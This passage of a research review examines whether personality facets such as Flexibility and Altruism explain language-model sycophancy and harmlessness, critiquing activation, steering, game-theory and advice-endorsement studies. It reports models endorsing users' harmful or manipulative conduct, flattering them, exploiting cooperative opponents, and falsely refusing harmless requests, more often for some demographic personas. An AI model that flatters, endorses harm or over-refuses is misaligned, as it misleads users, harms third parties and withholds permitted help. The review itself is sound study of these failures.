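That average overstates how well the judge could tell the three modes apart. The judge identified the sycophancy-resistant persona 92.2% of the time and approval-seeking 72.0%, but warmth 48.6% and conflict avoidance 18.7%, slightly worse than chance. It mistook conflict avoidance for warmth about half the time. The main visible difference among the modes was flattery, which averaged 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 for approval-seeking, 0.68 for warmth and 0.52 for conflict avoidance.

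The prompts may explain much of this confusion. The warmth persona's instructions mention avoiding conflict and seeking approval, so they overlap with both of the other modes.

Because the activations separated the modes perfectly, Jain and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a family of distinct modes that look alike from outside. But the comparison between text and activations was uneven, because the activation classifier learned from about 3,000 labelled examples while the judge of the text worked from a written rubric. A text classifier trained on thousands of labelled replies might have done much better than the judge's 57.8%.

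### Do the facets cause the sycophancy?

Separable activations don't show that Flexibility, or any other facet, causes sycophancy. The researchers chose the facets before the experiment and wrote them into the prompts. The classifier then showed that the model processes the three prompts differently, as it would three different prompts on an unrelated topic.

The choice of facets was also fairly open. In 2025, Jain and colleagues proposed five combinations of facets, only two of which included Flexibility. The enthusiastic, flattering kind had low Fairness in that version and low Sincerity in the next, though no experimental result had shown that the earlier facets were wrong.

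The prompts didn't isolate the facets either. All three sycophantic personas have high Flexibility, so comparing them with one another can't reveal its effect. Comparing them with the neutral persona can't isolate it either, because several other traits also change. Each prompt also instructs the model, more or less directly, to give way. The conflict-avoidant prompt, for instance, describes a persona that readily adjusts its position when it senses pushback. A model that follows this instruction will give way whether or not it has anything like Flexibility.

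Jain and colleagues ran causal tests on the modes, but not on the facets. They added each mode's main directions to the activations of the neutral persona. On average, this reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. The results for warmth and conflict avoidance varied so widely between situations that their averages are hard to interpret. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic persona had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output. The directions can therefore produce approval-seeking, but the model can be sycophantic without them.

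The researchers' best reply is a test without persona prompts. They wrote 20 new scenarios for each mode, and a new classifier sorted 58 of the 60 correctly (96.7%), so persona wording was not the only thing a classifier could detect.

The scenarios still differ in topic. The warmth scenarios involve a vulnerable person who wants reassurance, the approval scenarios offer a reward such as a promotion, and the conflict scenarios involve someone hostile. The classifier also used activations from before the model had written any reply, so its accuracy did not depend on whether the model then agreed or disagreed. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the scenario text.

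A better test is whether the classifier trained on personas can sort the new scenarios. At first it did little better than guessing, getting 35% right at layer 18, where guessing would give 33%. After the researchers adjusted for the overall difference between the two sets of activations, its accuracy rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22, the best of the six layers they tried.

The 81.7% is evidence that the personas and the scenarios have something in common, but that could just be subject matter. The approval-seeking persona talks about recognition and social standing, and its scenarios offer recognition and promotion. The conflict-avoidant persona fears backlash, and its scenarios threaten retaliation. A classifier that had learned to detect status and threat would transfer well even if the model had no separate modes of sycophancy.

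A cleaner experiment would compute a direction for Flexibility from prompts about everyday compromise that contain no flattery or factual errors. Researchers would then add it to a default assistant and measure how often the assistant abandons correct answers, how much it praises bad work and how often it accepts valid corrections. If Flexibility causes yielding, abandonment of correct answers should rise much more than praise for bad work. Repeating this with directions for Altruism and Sincerity would show whether kindness or insincerity has the same effect.

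### Is the tuned model conflict-avoidant by default?

Jain and colleagues also found that the neutral persona's activations were closest to those of the conflict-avoidant persona 84.7% of the time, but its replies most often resembled those of the approval-seeking persona. They suggest that RLHF may have made the model internally conflict-avoidant, even though it sounds eager for approval.

This would matter a great deal for measuring agreeableness, because an assistant's manner would be a poor guide to why it agrees. But the evidence is weak. The neutral persona is also a character, described as a balanced and honest person, rather than the default assistant. Its average sycophancy score was 0.35, compared with 0.87 for the conflict-avoidant persona. The neutral persona may be closest to the conflict-avoidant one only because the conflict-avoidant prompt changed the activations least.

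The study also has no base model for comparison. If the untuned Gemma showed the same pattern, RLHF couldn't be the cause. Running the same analysis on the base model and on versions saved after each stage of tuning would test the claim directly.

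## Testing the scores against harmlessness

A model that gives in to users may still refuse to help them hurt anyone, so a sycophancy test can't show whether agreeable models are also harmless. Researchers have tested for harm in several ways, but they have almost always compared the results with overall agreeableness rather than its individual facets.

### What counts as a harmlessness measure

The most direct measure of harmlessness is how often a model refuses harmful requests, such as a request to forge a prescription. Another is how often it endorses harmful conduct when a user describes it and wants approval rather than help. Researchers can also give the model a task and check whether it harms other people along the way, for example by lying to a customer to close a sale. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A model that refuses harmful requests may still tell a user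 he was right to lie to his wife, because he isn't asking for anything it would normally refuse.

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on refusal rate, so a good refusal test mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studied false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request. False refusals depended mainly on the model and also on the task, and they were significantly more common with some demographic personas, such as Black and transgender ones.

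Altruism and cooperation in games are easier to score, but they are only a partial stand-in for harmlessness. A model could give away all its winnings in a game and still write a convincing phishing email for a polite user. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) found that steering models towards agreeableness made them lie less and sacrifice more for the common good, but also made them easier to exploit.

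The same move in a game can also come from opposite motives. Ferraz and colleagues (2026) assigned dark-trait levels to models in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In the human study they used for comparison, people with darker personalities made fair offers less often but accepted unfair ones more often. In those people, accepting an unfair offer was associated with self-interest, even though it looks accommodating.

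### Altruistic self-ratings and altruistic choices

The nearest thing to a test of a single facet is a study of altruism. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, gave 24 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, three tests:

- A 15-item questionnaire on altruism, written for AI assistants and rated from 1 to 7.
- Seventeen scenarios with one selfish and one altruistic option, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all.
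- A word-sorting task based on the Implicit Association Test, in which the model labels words such as "generous" and "greedy" as self-interest or other-interest.

The average self-rating was 77.5% of the way up the scale, and the models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time.

| Measures compared | Correlation across models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating and choices | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.66 |
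| Word sorting and self-rating | 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.65 |
| Word sorting and choices | 0.22 | −0.19 to 0.57 |

None of the three correlations is significant. Andric concludes that what models say about their values doesn't predict what they do, but the data don't support so firm a conclusion. In people, a correlation of 0.36 between a personality trait and a specific action would be high, and a study would need about 60 models to have an 80% chance of detecting one that size. The 0.36 estimate also depends heavily on individual models. It falls to 0.24 without GPT-OSS 120B, which scored low on both measures, and rises to 0.41 without Llama 3.1 8B, which rated itself far lower than any other model did.

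The word-sorting result is less informative. Versions of the test for people measure reaction times, which a language model doesn't have, so Andric counted how often the model put the words in the expected category. Almost any competent model can classify "generous" as a word about other people. Ten of the 24 models scored above 0.9 out of 1, which left little variation to correlate with other measures.

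Andric calls the 12-point gap between self-ratings and choices overconfidence, and finds a gap of more than five points in 18 models. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, rating itself at 89% and choosing altruistically 56% of the time. But the two percentages measure different things. A self-rating of 6 out of 7 for valuing helpfulness isn't a prediction that the model will recommend giving away all of a friend's money in five cases out of six. A tendency to agree with any statement can also raise the self-rating, because only three of the 15 items are reverse-keyed. A model that answered 6 to everything would score 70%.

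The choices are a doubtful measure of good behaviour too. Andric told the models that they were advising a friend, so any generous choice used someone else's money. In one scenario, the friend must either swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and a careful adviser could well recommend waiting. In a pilot that included a balanced option, every model chose it every time. The final scores therefore show which way a model leans when it has to pick an extreme, and changing one answer moves its score by about six points.

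One questionnaire item does concern harmlessness. It covers whether the model is unlikely to challenge a user who can get away with a selfish choice that slightly harms others. The published results combine this item with the other 14, so they don't show whether models that answer that they would challenge such a user actually do so.

### Assigning high and low agreeableness

Experiments that assign a personality can show the effect of telling a model to be disagreeable, but not what a default assistant's own score predicts. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) put a personality description in the system prompt of five models and then ran safety and capability benchmarks. The high-agreeableness description listed adjectives such as "extremely trustful", "extremely honest" and "extremely sympathetic",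 and the low-agreeableness description listed their opposites. Each list covered all six IPIP-NEO agreeableness facets at once.

Low agreeableness badly damaged the models' moral judgement, measured with the commonsense questions from the ETHICS benchmark. It usually had little effect on their general knowledge, measured with MMLU, a broad exam. It also made every model less likely to change its answer to a factual question after the user rejected it. The table shows the change from the default assistant in percentage points.

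| Model | Correct moral judgements | Correct MMLU answers | Answers changed when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −30.1 | −0.8 | −7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −32.0 | −1.8 | −27.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −20.2 | −1.4 | −38.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | −28.6 | −4.4 | −72.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | −20.0 | −10.9 | −33.6 |

Moral judgement and compliance fell together, but they may depend on different facets. "Extremely immoral" could have caused one drop and "extremely uncooperative" the other. Rerunning the benchmarks with one facet's adjectives at a time would show whether each drop has a separate cause.

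The moral judgement scores may have dropped mostly because the models followed the prompt. All five scored below 50%, where guessing would get about half the questions right. They probably identified the better answer and picked the other one, as an immoral character would.

High agreeableness had much less effect. Moral judgement changed by between −3.4 and +3.6 points, and the rate of changed answers rose clearly in two models, barely moved in two and fell in one. The prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's agreeableness score on the 300-item IPIP-NEO from 3.17 to 4.72 out of 5, but its moral judgement improved by just 1.6 points, so a default score already near the top of the scale doesn't explain the small effect in that model. By default, DeepSeek-V3 also did as well on the moral questions as GPT-4.1 (71.5% and 71.4%), although GPT-4.1's self-reported agreeableness score was almost a point higher.

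Fitz and colleagues also tried a prompt for medium agreeableness. With it, all five models changed fewer answers when challenged, and moral judgement fell by at most 6.7 points. But medium settings of unrelated traits often worked about as well, so the cause was probably something in the wording of the medium prompts rather than agreeableness. In Llama 3 70B, for example, the share of changed answers fell from 79.2% to 37.6% with medium agreeableness and to 39.1% with medium extraversion.

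None of these benchmarks counts refusals or harmful acts. ETHICS tests whether a model can judge conduct. Another benchmark in the study, WMDP, tests for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, which a model can have without sharing.

*Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025) tests harmful output more directly, using the HEXACO. Across three models, prompts for high agreeableness or high Honesty-Humility reduced bias, while prompts for low agreeableness increased both bias and toxicity. Low Honesty-Humility sometimes appeared to reduce toxicity, but it also made the output less sincere. Flattery tends to avoid rude language, so an insincere model can look harmless when judged by its toxicity score.

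Training experiments give stronger evidence that self-description and safety are connected. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that a model became safer after adversarial training on IPIP statements, with no harmful requests in the training data. The training prompt allowed the model to refuse a question that conflicted with its values, which could have taught it to refuse in general. The researchers removed that permission, retrained the model, and concluded that the gain in safety didn't depend on it. This shows that changing how a model describes itself can change how safely it behaves, but not that the scores of two finished assistants reveal which is safer.

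### Cooperation with different opponents

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) measured the agreeableness of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, then had them play a game. Each model took the BFI 20 times. Their agreeableness scores were almost identical (4.24, 4.27 and 4.27), about 0.8 standard deviations above the human average.

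The game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The models played 100 games against simple programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random and one that copies its opponent's last move.

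Cooperation means different things against different opponents, and the average cooperation rate mixes them. Defecting against a player who always cooperates leaves that player with 3 fewer points a round, which is as close as the game comes to harming someone. Cooperating with a player who always defects just hands over points, which is more like giving way.

With no personality in the prompt, the three models played differently despite their matching BFI scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated with the constant defector far more than GPT-4o did. GPT-5 often cooperated until the last round and then defected, when the other player could no longer retaliate.

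Sakai and colleagues then put a set of Big Five scores in the prompt and changed one at a time to 1 or 5. Agreeableness affected cooperation more than any other trait. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with the player who always did. The researchers conclude that no model became clearly exploitative, which is hard to reconcile with taking 5 points a round from a player who never retaliates.

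Setting agreeableness to 5 mostly made GPT-4o easier to exploit. Compared with its results when the prompt contained its own measured scores, it cooperated significantly more only with the constant defector and the random player. Telling GPT-5 its own scores raised its cooperation with the constant cooperator and the reciprocating players to nearly 100%, but hardly changed how it treated the constant defector. This is roughly how a kind assistant that doesn't give way to everybody should behave. However, the prompt contained a single agreeableness score, so the result can't be attributed to any particular facet.

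### When agreeing with the user is the harm

In these games the model harms or protects an opponent directly. In ordinary use, the person at risk is often someone the user is talking about, in which case sycophancy and harmlessness can conflict. Cheng and colleagues measured this with three sets of messages: general requests for advice, Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and statements about harmful actions such as forging a supervisor's signature.

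Its headline result, that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, looks like a relative increase but seems to be in percentage points. On requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models were 48 points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models endorsed the user in 51% of cases, against a human rate of zero, because the researchers had selected posts where the verdict went against the author. On the harmful actions, the models' rate was 47%. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 49. (A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues rounded the result to 50%.)

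The 47% figure matters most for harmlessness, but it is easy to misread because it counts only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model gave about 1,432 such replies to the 6,560 statements, so clear endorsements made up roughly one in ten of all replies. That share may be too low, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The published comparison gives no human rate for these statements.

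The harm can reach other people through the user. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who got a version that challenged them. Another experiment varied the tone of the reply separately from its content, and a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on either outcome. The damage came from endorsing the user's conduct, which an assistant can avoid while still being warm.

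Models look much safer in *The Company You Keep* by Lu, Henestrosa and colleagues (2026). The researchers wrote 64 scenarios about manipulative, narcissistic or callous behaviour, each in a mild, medium and severe version. In every prompt the user describes what they did, justifies it and asks for approval. Overall, GPT-4o classified 90.4% of the replies as challenging the behaviour, 5.1% as ambivalent, 3.8% as reinforcing it and 0.8% as refusals. The table also includes a software-assigned "caring" score, from 0 to 1, for the tone of the replies that challenged the user.

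| Model | Challenged the user | Reinforced the behaviour | Reinforced it in mild versions | Caring tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 95.8% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 85.4% | 9.9% | 23.4% | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 4.7% | 12.5% | 0.28 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that too much warmth weakens a model's resistance, since Llama was the warmest model and challenged users least often, while Claude was the coolest and never reinforced bad behaviour. The other two models don't fit this pattern, because Qwen reinforced bad behaviour about 20 times as often as GPT-5 did, even though Qwen's tone was cooler. Four models are too few to settle the question, but the experiment by Cheng and colleagues also suggests that tone isn't the main problem.

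No model reinforced the behaviour in a severe version, so all the failures involve milder conduct, where the right reply is sometimes debatable. In one mild prompt, the user says they stepped on ants at the age of six or seven and asks whether that was normal. A reply that it was counts as reinforcement, though many parents would say the same. A clearer failure involves a user who pretended to have tried rock climbing to bond with a job interviewer, which Qwen praised as excellent interview strategy.

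The gap between 47% and 3.8% is smaller than it looks, because Lu and colleagues counted every reply. Their rate for mild versions, 9.4%, is close to the one in ten for Cheng's harmful statements. The prompts also differ, and a user who describes obvious manipulation and adds "that's normal, right?" may make a model more cautious. Newer models probably don't explain the whole gap. GPT-4o was in both studies and reinforced only 2–3% of Lu's prompts, though it was grading its own replies.

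### The facet test that nobody has run

No published study seems to relate a model's sympathy, morality or fairness score to whether it refuses harmful requests, endorses harmful conduct or harms others. Andric measured altruism but compared it with generosity. Shah and colleagues scored characters on altruism and sympathy but tested them only for sycophancy. Cheng and Lu measured behaviour without giving the models an inventory. The items' wording suggests that Altruism should go with harmlessness and Flexibility with yielding, but there is no direct evidence for or against this.

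Most of the materials for a test already exist. Lu and colleagues have released their 192 prompts, and a researcher could give them to Andric's 24 models along with a HEXACO inventory that includes Altruism. The mild versions of the prompts would be the most useful, because the reinforcement rate cannot correlate with any facet if it is zero for every model. Even then, with only 24 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.55 or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

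Adding Andric's item about challenging a selfish user would show whether a question about the behaviour itself predicts that behaviour better than a general facet does. However, the direct questions that Kocielnik and colleagues asked did not predict behaviour in a separate conversation.

These prompts have an advantage over ordinary harmful requests because the two kinds of agreeableness favor opposite responses. Suppose a user ignores a partner who wants to talk about feelings, and asks the model to confirm that the partner should toughen up. Agreeing with the user means siding against the partner. If high Flexibility makes a model more likely to agree and high Altruism makes it less likely, the facets measure different things in models too.
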